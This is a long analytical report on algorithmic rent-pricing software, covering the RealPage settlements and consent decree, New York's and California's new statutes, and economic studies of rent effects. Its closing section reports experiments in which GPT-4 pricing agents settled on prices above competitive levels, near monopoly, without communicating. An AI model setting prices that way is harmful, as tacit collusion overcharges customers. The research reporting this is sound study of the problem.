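In June 2026, the nine states' suit in North Carolina was continuing against RealPage, Camden, Pinnacle and Willow Bridge, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Announces $7 Million Settlement with LivCor Over Rent-Pricing Manipulation*. Camden and Pinnacle are among the landlords that settled with the class. RealPage has argued that its settlement with the Justice Department leaves the states nothing to sue over. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject that argument.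 The District's suit also continues and has no trial date.

### Settlements as evidence

Plaintiffs in other cases have tried to use the RealPage settlements as evidence about shared pricing tools. In December 2025, lawyers for the doctors suing Zelis asked the Massachusetts court to take judicial notice of the settlements, which means accepting the documents without further proof. Their request, *Plaintiffs’ Request for Judicial Notice* (Paul, Fait, Hawn and colleagues, 2025), argued that the settlements supported the doctors' view that an outside pricing service can harm competition. Zelis and the insurers replied that the documents were irrelevant.

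The defendants have the stronger argument. A judge can accept that RealPage and the Justice Department signed a settlement, but they agreed in it that the settlement would not be evidence against either of them on any issue. LivCor goes further in the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), where it "specifically denies" any wrongdoing. Federal evidence rules also generally stop a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid.

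The size of a payment is only slightly more informative. A landlord that pays $56 million probably sees a real chance of losing. But because each defendant is liable for the whole loss, even a small chance can justify a large payment, as it did for the landlord with a 5% risk. Many of the smaller payments may also be less than the cost of defending an antitrust case at trial.

The $360 million also doesn't show that landlords are more to blame than RealPage. RealPage has paid little because it hasn't settled with the tenants and no court has ruled against it. The documents and witnesses the landlords have promised may reveal more about responsibility than the settlement amounts do, because they could show what each landlord knew about its competitors when it gave RealPage its data.

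## Who must change: the consent decree and the new statutes

The landlords' payments compensate tenants for past rents, while RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department restricts what its software may do in future. The settlement is a consent decree, an agreement that becomes a court order, so a judge can punish RealPage for contempt if it breaks the terms. The parties filed it in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

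A consent decree restricts only the company that signed it and those acting with it. New York and California have passed laws that also apply to companies nobody has sued. The rules differ in whom they bind and in whether anyone has to prove an agreement, which has often been the hardest part of a plaintiff's case.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it require an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage's decree | The provider, including how data flow through its software | No |
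| Landlords' decrees | The user | No |
| New York's rule for software companies | The provider | Yes, but licensing the software may count as helping landlords agree |
| New York's rule for landlords (blocked for now) | The user | No, the law treats following the software as an agreement |
| California's conspiracy rule | Provider and users | Yes |
| California's coercion rule | Any provider or user that coerces another firm | No, but it requires coercion |

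### What RealPage may still learn from competitors' data

The decree's first aim, according to the Federal Register, is to stop competing landlords from exchanging sensitive data through RealPage. The *Proposed Final Judgment* against RealPage applies to "nonpublic" data, including the rents tenants actually pay, discounts, vacancies, lease dates, the number of people who visit or apply, and each landlord's settings in the software. RealPage can still use public asking rents.

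Separate rules apply to running the software and training it. The Department of Justice explains that running it means producing recommendations for a landlord's own floor plans and apartments. Training happens beforehand, when RealPage analyses past data to build or adjust the models that produce them.

With a few exceptions, RealPage may not use other owners' nonpublic data, however old, while the software runs. If the building across the street filled up last night, the software can no longer use that building's private records to raise tonight's recommended rent. This stops the most direct form of the pooling that the government alleged.

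RealPage may train models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. For example, it can't use data from an 18-month lease signed 13 months ago, because the lease is still active. An exception allows database backups that are at least 16 months old when the model goes into use, so a two-year lease signed 17 months earlier could help train a model while the tenant is still paying that rent.

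RealPage may use other owners' old rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. The training data includes rents because the tenant's decision depends on the price. RealPage may not use the same data to calculate a market rent or to rank a building's rents against the market.

These limits hide a competitor's current position, but they do less to restrict what the software has learned about tenants from landlords' combined data. A model that has learned how large an increase tenants will accept before moving out is useful to a landlord who wants to raise the rent, and that knowledge would still come partly from competitors' leases.

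The limits on geography reduce that advantage. Models trained on other owners' nonpublic data generally can't distinguish one part of the country from another. But the three main models, which predict applications and renewals, may distinguish states, though nothing smaller. So RealPage could learn that tenants in Texas renew more often than tenants in Ohio, but not that landlords in one Dallas neighbourhood can charge more than those in the next. RealPage had to retrain any model that didn't comply.

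RealPage also may not show one landlord another's nonpublic data in any form, even if the figures are averaged, stripped of names or several years old. This rule is stricter than the one for training, where the age of the data matters.

### New buildings and shared formulas

A new building has no leasing history, so the software needs other data for its first forecasts. RealPage must first look for a comparable building with the same owner. If there is none, it may use another owner's data from outside the metropolitan area until the new building has two years of its own data. It may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in one area.

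A similar rule applies to "synthetic curves", estimates of supply or demand that RealPage creates without any nonpublic data. RealPage may not use the same curve for different owners' buildings in one metropolitan area. Suppose it created a curve in which a 5% rent increase drives away hardly any tenants. If it used that curve for every new building in Phoenix, they would all tend to raise their rents, even though their owners had shared no lease data.

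The rule on synthetic curves therefore covers a problem that a check for pooled data would miss, but it is narrow. RealPage can still sell the same program to every landlord in Phoenix. The decree has no general rule about what that program maximises, so it could still optimise for cartel prices without pooling any data.

The American Antitrust Institute raised this concern during the public review of the settlement, asking in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the individual terms would stop RealPage from "setting common pricing rules".

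It also asked why landlords may still enter information about competitors themselves. If a property manager learns a neighbour's rents and types them into the program, RealPage can use them in that manager's recommendations but may not train on them or pass them to another owner. RealPage's program LRO already relied mainly on competitor information that landlords entered, so this exception preserves an existing practice. Landlords who exchange rents by telephone could therefore still use them in RealPage's software, although the exchange itself could violate the Sherman Act.

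### Features that favoured increases

The decree also changes how the software turns its forecasts into rents. Under one rule, the limits on how far a recommendation can rise or fall from one day to the next must now be equal. Unequal limits can push rents up even when demand has not changed overall. Suppose a program lets a rent of $2,000 rise by 5% a day but fall by only 2%. After one strong day and one weak one, the rent is $2,058. With a limit of 5% both ways, it would be $1,995.

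RealPage must also let users set the program so that its recommended rents can fall as far below the competitors' range as they can rise above it. The government had alleged that the program would not go below the range. The change matters because a landlord competing for tenants may want to undercut everyone nearby. However, landlords have to choose the setting, and those content with high rents have little reason to look for it.

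The software may no longer lower its target for the number of leases, except to round to a whole number. A cartel usually has to sell less to charge more, so this rule limits the software's ability to raise rents by planning for empty apartments. When a group of similar apartments reaches its target, the software may still recommend a rent increase, but only using that building's own information.

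Landlords can keep using automatic acceptance if they set their own limits, including the largest increase and decrease. RealPage may not discourage them from rejecting a recommendation, reward them for accepting one, or give its own staff incentives to get recommendations accepted. Landlords may still record why they overrode the program. These terms target the pressure that pricing advisers allegedly put on property managers, and they prevent RealPage from punishing clients that depart from a common price.

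Not every increase depends on pressure. If landlords accept the recommendations because they make money, the right to refuse will change little.

### Surveys, meetings and inspections

RealPage must stop using surveys to collect nonpublic rents and vacancies for use in pricing. Otherwise, it could get by telephone some of the data it can no longer take from landlords' systems. But the decree treats as public whatever a landlord tells anyone "who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter". Yardi had its agents pose as renters to gather rents, and RealPage might argue that it can do the same. However, the decree's definition of public information excludes sensitive information that RealPage obtains by communicating with landlords, unless that information is readily available elsewhere.

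RealPage's user group can still meet to discuss how the software works, but RealPage may not use the meetings to discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on nonpublic data. An antitrust compliance officer must attend or send someone trained in antitrust law, and must report any forbidden discussion to the government within 30 days. RealPage's pricing advisers must swear each year that they have not shared other landlords' data.

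The court will appoint a monitor if the government asks for one. The government chooses the candidate and RealPage pays. The term is normally three years and can be extended by 18 months. The monitor can question staff and read the code, the records of how the models were trained, and the documents showing how the models set rents. The training records matter because the code alone doesn't show what data a model was trained on.

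Tenants may never learn what the monitor finds, because the reports go to the government and generally stay confidential. The government can use them in its own legal proceedings.

RealPage also promised to help the government in its case against the landlords, with documents, testimony and up to 100 hours of interviews with employees. Under the text filed in November 2025, RealPage has to do this only after it settles with all the states that had joined the federal lawsuit. Nine of them were still pursuing their claims in June 2026, so the promise may have produced little evidence by then.

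The decree lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. It can also reopen the case within five years if the terms prove inadequate. If it accuses RealPage of a breach, it has to show only that the breach is more likely than not, and doesn't have to prove that any landlords conspired.

### What the landlords accepted

The Justice Department has made separate agreements with landlords, covering what software they use and what they tell competitors. Greystar's was filed in August 2025, and a judge approved it the following March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). Greystar may not use pricing software that relies on competitively sensitive data, or share such data with other landlords.

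Greystar manages apartments for many different owners, so it could pool their data without an outside company. Its decree forbids combining data from buildings with different owners to recommend rents, according to PolicyRisk's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, a summary of the official notice. Greystar must also obtain certifications from software vendors about their use of data, train its staff, and accept a monitor in some circumstances. The certifications give Greystar a reason to ask how a tool works before buying it, which few landlords seem to have had before the lawsuits.

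LivCor accepted similar restrictions on software and sharing in December 2025, according to the Department of Justice. Cortland's January 2025 settlement instead required it either to stop using RealPage and other outside pricing software or to use them under a compliance monitor (Federal Register, 2025). The decree also restricts the data in Cortland's own pricing software. PolicyRisk's *Feds Bust Rental Giants for Secret Price-Fixing Scheme* lists another proposed decree, with Pinnacle.

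Willow Bridge, another landlord, agreed to a stricter rule than RealPage in one respect. According to the Department of Justice, the decree proposed in July 2026 bars any pricing program that Willow Bridge develops from using other companies' nonpublic data, either in training or while it runs. RealPage may train on such data once they are a year old. The reason may be that RealPage rents out no apartments, whereas a landlord that trained its own program on competitors' leases would receive their data directly.

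The landlords that settled with tenants made a similar promise. Patterson Belknap reported that they agreed to withhold their data from RealPage's pool and not to use its software if it relies on competitors' nonpublic data. A landlord that also signed an agreement with the government therefore has to answer to both the tenants and the government if it resumes pooling data.

### Does the decree change anything?

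Critics of the RealPage settlement think it required too little of the company. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) noted that RealPage paid no penalty, admitted nothing, and committed to changes it had already made. Common Dreams' *RealPage Sues New York* called the deal "corporate-friendly".

RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman seemed pleased with it for much the same reason. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes him thanking the department for its "willingness to bless the legality of RealPage's prior and planned product changes".

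Weissman overstates what the decree does. It does not declare the redesigned software lawful, and it leaves states and cities free to impose stricter rules. It also reserves the federal government's right to bring other claims.

After the department responded to public comments on the settlement, the judge approved it. The critics are right that the decree may have changed little about the software that day. But it prevents RealPage from quietly returning to the old design while the decree lasts, whereas a company that changes its product voluntarily can change it back when the lawsuits end. The more serious weakness is that a common provider can still learn from competitors' old leases and offer them all the same pricing rules.

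The decree also does not apply to other providers. Yardi, for instance, can use any data that the law and its contracts allow. A state that wants the same rule for everyone has to pass a statute.

### New York's ban covers public data

New York's law on rent-setting software took effect on 15 December 2025, and according to Multifamily Dive it was the first such ban by a state. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) sets out what software must do to perform a "coordinating function":

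1. It collects past or current rents, supply levels or lease end dates from at least two owners or managers that do not belong to the same company.
2. It analyses that information by computer, which includes using it to train an algorithm.
3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

New York's law makes no exception for public or old data. If RealPage trained a model on leases that ended two years ago, it could comply with the federal decree and still perform a coordinating function under New York's law. The law exempts software that calculates limits under rent regulation and affordable housing programs.

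The law has separate rules for providers and landlords. A provider may not help landlords agree not to compete, "including by operating or licensing" software that performs a coordinating function. Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* notes that this rule stops an outside company from doing for competing landlords what they could not do directly.

Landlords may not set rents based on such software's recommendations. The law treats doing so as an unlawful agreement, even if they haven't agreed on anything with a competitor. This removes the need to connect the landlords with one another, which was the hardest part for tenants in the RealPage and Yardi cases. Both rules require the company to have acted knowingly or recklessly, so a landlord would have a defence if it reasonably believed that a program used only the landlord's own records.

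The law is broad, which makes it easy to enforce but hard to justify in every case. In the two-hotel example, a tool that calculated each hotel's best reply to its competitor's published price left prices at the competitive level. A similar tool for apartments would probably be illegal in New York, even if the defendant showed that rents had not risen. Read literally, the definition might even cover a spreadsheet in which a landlord averages two neighbours' advertised rents, if copying an advertisement counts as collecting information from its owner.

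### RealPage's free speech case

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, on 26 November 2025, two days after the federal settlement was filed. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice and analysis. Foley & Lardner report that it also objected to the law's severe penalties and accused the state of viewpoint discrimination. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) asked the court to block the law while the case continued.

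James answered that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not speech. MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026) reports her view that landlords who use the recommendations create a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Such an arrangement normally also requires an understanding among the landlords, but the state's rule for landlords applies without one. The state can have good reasons to ban a tool that makes coordination easier, but it can't assume that everyone who uses the tool has joined a conspiracy.

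On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the rule for landlords while the case goes on. Devlin (2026) reports in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge held RealPage's recommendations to be commercial speech, even though software produces them. Commercial speech has less protection than political speech, but a law restricting it must still reasonably fit its purpose. Caproni thought RealPage would probably show that this rule did not.

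Caproni called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found the company only "marginally" likely to succeed. The ruling is preliminary and does not settle whether the law is unconstitutional. James has asked her to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*, and RealPage has opposed the request.

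The injunction covers only part of the law, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The separate rule for providers does not appear to be blocked, but it may be harder to enforce alone. It forbids a provider to facilitate an agreement between landlords, and the blocked rule treated landlords' use of the software as an agreement. Without the blocked rule, the state may have to show either that landlords actually agreed or that licensing the software is enough.

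A narrower ban might survive more easily. New York could, for example, forbid software companies to pool confidential leases but let them analyse advertised rents. That would fit the evidence of harm better, but landlords could still follow a common pricing rule based on public data.

Several other places have similar bans to defend. Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting* lists Jersey City, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Seattle, and HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) adds Minneapolis. These ordinances prohibit the use of rent-setting programs, so they mainly restrict landlords and, like New York's rule for landlords, do not require proof of a conspiracy. Caproni's ruling does not bind courts in those cities, but software companies can cite her reasoning there.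 Devlin expects the ruling to affect laws on personalised pricing too, in which a seller uses data about a customer to set that customer's price.

### California's rule on coercion

California's AB 325, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 6 October 2025, is less restrictive but covers every industry. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology shared by two or more firms that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Prices include wages, and commercial terms include the quantity and level of service. The definition could therefore cover hotel pricing software and a program that calculates insurers' payments to doctors.

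The definition applies whether or not the competitor data are public. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains that public data can also enable collusion if competitors process them in the same way. A tool that only one company uses falls outside the definition.

Unlike New York, California does not forbid firms from using a shared tool independently. Its first new rule adds little, because it applies when firms use or distribute the tool as part of a conspiracy that already violates the state's Cartwright Act. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe the result as the same prohibited conduct with a lower pleading standard.

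The second, newer rule bars a firm that uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Pillsbury treats this as a separate offence, so on its reading a plaintiff does not have to prove a conspiracy. The rule could apply to a provider that pressures its customers or to one user that pressures another.

The law doesn't define coercion, and Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) points to the uncertainty this creates. Threatening to end a landlord's licence unless it charges the recommended rent seems a strong example of coercion. Requiring a written reason for each override, or having an adviser complain to the manager's supervisor, qualifies less clearly. Harrington and Ortner's model suggests that where courts draw the line matters, because a provider that can withdraw useful software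 may rarely need to do so. If courts accept only open threats as coercion, the rule will miss much of this unspoken pressure.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. It argued that retailers, banks and airlines use pricing algorithms to respond to demand, that collusion was already illegal, and that the bill would take away "a valuable tool". Supporters replied that shared software lets companies coordinate without communicating directly, and that existing law made it too hard to bring a case against them.

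The Chamber's objection is stronger against New York's law than against the one California enacted. In part of its statement, the Chamber attacks a ban on algorithms that use "nonpublic competitor data", a phrase that is not in the final text. Bloomberg Government's *Algorithmic Pricing Restrictions Pass California Legislature* (2025) reported that the bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, narrowed it before it passed. A shop that independently buys software to follow its competitors' advertised prices does not violate the final version. It might still pay lawyers to confirm this, because the definition covers so many tools.

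### Easier to sue, but not to win

AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit. A complaint under the Cartwright Act now only has to describe a plausible conspiracy. It does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This applies to every kind of conspiracy under the Act, whether or not it involves software.

California's new law departs less from the federal standard than the legislature's analysis suggests. The analysis says that federal plaintiffs must rule out independent conduct, but in *MultiPlan* a federal judge let the doctors' claims proceed even though the insurers had a plausible innocent explanation. The new law should still help in California, because it stops a judge from demanding more at that stage, before the plaintiffs have seen how the software works.

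The tenants in *Mach* would probably have lost under AB 325 too. Yardi's program used rents from comparable buildings, so it might have counted as a common pricing algorithm. But the new standard applies only to complaints, and the tenants' complaint had already survived. Markman ruled against them later because the evidence showed no agreement. To win without proving an agreement, they would have needed evidence that Yardi or a landlord had coerced someone into charging the recommended rent.

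## What rent and price data show

No court has yet found how much shared software raised anyone's rent or room rate. Economists have tried to measure the effect, mostly for American apartments. They need to know which landlords used the software and what those landlords would otherwise have charged. They must then determine whether any difference came from joint pricing or just better forecasts.

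Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) made the most detailed attempt in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They had yearly asking rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, and their sample reached 37,216 buildings by 2019.

No public register lists the landlords that use pricing software, so Calder-Wang and Kim compiled a list by hand from archived conference surveys, providers' announcements of new customers and management companies' social media. By 2019 a quarter of the buildings, with about a third of the apartments, used such software, as did all 20 of the largest management companies. Calder-Wang and Kim's count of 2.42 million apartments is close to the 2.55 million that RealPage's own disclosures imply.

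The records name each building's manager only for 2019, so some buildings may be counted as users before they started using the software. The data stop before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020, so the results concern its older program YieldStar and LRO, which a competitor owned until RealPage bought it in December 2017.

### Better forecasts or joint pricing

Software can raise rents by detecting sooner that demand has grown, or by recommending the rents that earn its users the most as a group. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each explanation predicts.

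| Comparison | If the software only reacts faster to demand | If its users price jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a weak market | Users charge less and have fewer empty apartments | Users charge the same or more and have more empty apartments |
| Users and non-users in a strong market | Users charge more and have more empty apartments | Users charge the same or more and have more empty apartments |
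| Users with many or few other users nearby | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | More users nearby means higher rents and lower occupancy |

During the 2008–2010 recession, users of the software charged less than non-users and filled more of their apartments, so the software must have helped them react to demand. This supports the National Apartment Association's (2026) argument that such programs can benefit competition. In the recovery, users charged more and had more vacancies, but either explanation predicts that.

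Users' buildings are newer and taller and have more luxury amenities than other landlords' buildings, which could distort this comparison. The pattern remained when Calder-Wang and Kim followed the same buildings over time and compared them with others of similar quality in the same city. It also remained when they predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where its manager worked. They used this prediction because a manager with buildings in many states is unlikely to buy software because of conditions at one of them.

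The comparison between neighbourhoods suggests joint pricing. Where more nearby buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Growing demand can't easily explain this, because it would fill apartments. New construction could leave more apartments empty, but it would normally push rents down. But rising costs could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim then ran a more formal test.

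### Inferring costs from rents

The formal test starts with a model of how renters in ten cities choose apartments. A typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses 3.26% of its demand. If all the buildings in the data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only 1.30%, because tenants would have fewer cheaper alternatives.

Each explanation then implies a different cost for the landlord. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500. In this model, a landlord acting alone would charge about $460 more than it costs to let the apartment, so the cost would be about $1,040. If joint pricing adds $25 to that margin, the cost would be about $1,015. Nobody outside the company can see the true cost, but it shouldn't depend on how many similar buildings are nearby. If the costs implied by one explanation vary with the number of close competitors, that explanation probably has the margin wrong.

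Data from 2009 to 2017 fit joint pricing better than independent pricing among users of the same program. The test statistic was 2.93 for YieldStar and 2.67 for LRO, where anything above 1.96 is significant by the usual standard. The test found no significant evidence of joint pricing between users of different programs. It shows only which of the two explanations fits better, and both could be wrong.

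The evidence of joint pricing is almost as strong for LRO as for YieldStar, although the government says YieldStar relied more on pooled private data. This weakens the case for blaming the pooled data. A common pricing method may have been enough to raise rents, or the test may have detected something else that users of the same program have in common.

If the users of one program price jointly, RealPage's purchase of LRO should have raised rents most where both programs were popular, because it brought the two groups of users together. Calder-Wang and Kim found no such effect in the following year. Users may never have priced jointly, but the result could also be due to RealPage keeping the two programs separate after the purchase. UC Berkeley School of Information's *Key Findings* reports that RealPage use predicts higher rents, but that it is unclear whether coordination is the reason.

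*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) describes a "well-supported consensus" that this software raises rents above competitive levels. That seems too strong when so much depends on one study's model of costs. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a finer test of whether competing landlords could have reached the observed rents just by sharing information, or would have needed some way to punish undercutting to keep rents that high.

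### From $25 to $70 a month

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $24.90 a month to the average user's rent in 2019, less than 2% of the average rent in the ten cities. The figure rises to $53.10 if RealPage priced for its YieldStar and LRO customers as one group. The lower figure has better support, because the test for 2018 and 2019 could not distinguish full joint pricing across the merged company from independent pricing.

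The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* put the cost at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for tenants in buildings that used RealPage's programs.

| Estimate | Year | Cost per apartment each month | Cost to all such tenants in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, each program separately | 2019 | $24.90 | About $1.3 billion |
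| Calder-Wang and Kim, both programs together | 2019 | $53.10 | About $2.7 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 2023 | $70 | $3.8 billion |

The first two totals come from multiplying the monthly cost by 4.2 million apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim report $1.5 billion for the first, but their figures give about $1.26 billion.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains the White House method. An earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim had estimated that a 1% rent increase reduces demand by 4.79% if one building raises its rent alone, and by 1.93% if all buildings do. Suppose a quarter of a city's apartments use the same pricing program and rent for $2,000. The council put the program's users a quarter of the way from the first figure to the second, at about 4.08%. If $2,000 is the most profitable rent for the users as a group, the landlord's cost must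 be about $1,509. A landlord with that cost who set the rent alone would charge about $1,907, so coordination costs the tenant $93 a month.

This method assumes that landlords coordinated, so it would produce a positive cost for any program that several landlords used, even one with no effect on rents. The council acknowledged the assumption and relied on Calder-Wang and Kim's research to justify it. It also called its total a lower bound, because landlords without the software can raise rents when their competitors do, but the total is a lower bound only if the software's users coordinated. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

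The result also depends on the demand figures. With Calder-Wang and Kim's revised numbers, 3.26% and 1.30%, the cost in the example rises from $93 to $157. The $70 estimate is therefore best read as a rough indication of what coordination would cost if it happened.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Because a station's decision to adopt might depend on local conditions, they used its brand's adoption decisions to predict its own.

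The 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors reported that adopting pricing software raised gas stations' margins by 9%, but only at stations with a local competitor. If the software had merely improved forecasts, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did.

These are percentages of the margin, not of the price. A station that made 8 cents a litre would make about 10 cents after a 28% increase.

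A sudden change in a station's pricing doesn't reveal whose software caused it, so nobody knows whether the competing stations shared a provider. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss whether a provider might act as a hub for the stations that adopt its software. But two different programs might also have discouraged price cuts by responding to each other's prices. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it can't show that sharing a provider weakens it.

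### Scarce housing and full buildings

Mason (2026), in *Algorithmic Rental Pricing is an Affordable Housing Solution*, blames high rents on a shortage of housing, not on software. Resnikoff (2026), in *Every Causal Claim is a Counterfactual*, makes a similar argument with figures from Washington, DC, where the median rent rose 59% from 2001 to 2018. RealPage advertised that its software raised revenue by 2% to 7%. Even if the software had raised every rent in the city by 7%, the median rent would still have risen by about 49% without it.

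Resnikoff is right that the software can't account for most of the rent increase, and the Council of Economic Advisers also called the housing shortage the root cause. But a tenant who pays $2,000 mainly because housing is scarce can still be paying $25 too much because landlords coordinated.

A more technical objection is that landlords gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full. A landlord who raises the rent risks losing tenants to competitors, but competitors with full buildings can't take them. In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that this explains why the estimated effect on rents is so small, about 1.5% by their reading of the 2024 draft. Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

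The argument is plausible, but it supports a small effect rather than none. Ramoutar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found that when Chicago landlords bought competing buildings, rents rose and occupancy fell. Joint control of prices was therefore profitable in at least one large rental market. Buildings also aren't always full. Apartment List's *February 2026 Rental Market Recap* reported a record national vacancy rate of 7.3%.

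Doane and colleagues contrast the 1.5% with the 28% in Germany, but the 1.5% is a share of the rent, while the 28% is a share of the margin. In the $1,500 example, an extra $25 is about 5% of the landlord's margin, which is still much less than 28%, but the gap is smaller than they suggest.

They also argue that better forecasts reduce rents, because a landlord who is more certain about demand has less reason to keep an apartment empty while waiting for a better offer. They cite a study in which hotel mergers raised occupancy in markets with uncertain demand. Users' lower rents and fuller buildings in the recession fit this theory, but their higher rents and additional vacancies in the recovery do not.

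### Rents after the bans

If shared software raised rents, banning it should lower them. San Francisco's ban took effect in October 2024, according to the city's *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco*. Morgan Lewis's *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) lists later bans in Philadelphia, Providence and Minneapolis.

The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that asking rents still rose after the bans, by 16.9% in a year in San Francisco and 7.3% in New York City. Those figures don't show what rents would have been without the bans. Nationally, rents fell by 1.4% in the year to early 2026, so a fall after a ban wouldn't have shown the ban's effect either.

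A convincing study would compare former users of the software with other landlords in the same city, before and after the ban, and make the same comparison in a city without a ban. Nobody appears to have published such a study, or a study of rents after RealPage stopped using competitors' current private data. If rents stayed high after that change where many landlords used the program, pooled data may have mattered less than the common pricing method.

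### What an estimate can prove in court

Tenants who prove an unlawful agreement must still show that it raised their rent, and by how much. Estimates like these can help with both. If joint pricing had cost $25 a month in 3 million apartments for seven years, tenants would have overpaid by about $6.3 billion, or $19 billion in tripled damages. The landlords settled for $360 million. The calculation applies an estimate for 2019 to other years, but it shows why even a 2% effect could ruin a defendant that loses at trial.

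A damages expert would have to exclude any increase that came from lawful forecasting. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that both coordination and faster reactions to demand raised users' rents in Seattle in 2019, so a simple comparison with non-users would overstate the damages. In 2009 the same comparison would have missed the damages, because users there charged less overall even though coordination had slightly raised their rents. Estimates also vary widely around the average, reaching $78 a month in some areas, and defendants could use that variation to argue that tenants don't belong in a single class.

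Under the rule of reason, the same estimates can help show that an agreement harmed competition, but not that landlords made one. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Calder-Wang and Kim warn that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". A program could recommend the same rents because its provider designed it to maximise clients' joint profit or because it underestimated how many tenants would leave.

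Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a positive result could justify an investigation or count as a plus factor. That is reasonable, since such a result would give a court grounds to ask for the program's design and the landlords' emails. But a landlord who joined a conspiracy could look identical in the rent data to one who only bought the same software and followed its advice.

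## Experiments with language models that set prices or make the same decision

Rent data can't show whether landlords agreed on prices, but researchers who simulate a market know exactly what its sellers could tell one another. Since 2024, several teams have used such markets to study pricing by language models, programs like those behind ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and follow instructions in ordinary language. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that older learning algorithms often needed long training before they could set prices. But a firm can start using a language model to set prices with a page of instructions.

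The best-known language models are foundation models, which means many firms build different products on the same model. Competing hotels could buy pricing tools from different companies and still get their prices from one model.

### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 each set the price for one of two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each firm sold one product, which cost 1 to make. The products were similar but not identical, so a firm that charged slightly more than its rival lost only some of its customers. In theory, two competing firms would each charge 1.47 in this market, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92.

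Before each decision, an agent saw both firms' prices for up to 100 earlier rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It also read notes it had written in the previous round, since GPT-4 kept no memory between requests. The agents had no formula for demand and no way to send messages, and nobody told them their rival was a computer.

Fish and her co-authors compared two prompts, or sets of written instructions for an agent. Both included the goal of earning the highest profit in the long run. The first also included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

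Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the prompt reminding agents that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, 15% above that level. With the prompt warning about profitability, prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. Yet the reminder gave agents no new information, since those with the other prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more.

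A third prompt kept the reminder but said that profit now is better than profit later. In theory this should lower prices, because an impatient seller worries less about starting a price war. But the average price hardly changed, and the agents' notes were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars.

The notes also affected the prices. The researchers went back to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence, and ran the round again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average when the sentence was about avoiding a price war and fell by 0.038 when it was about undercutting. The replacement erased whatever else the agent had written, so the sentences may not account for the whole change.

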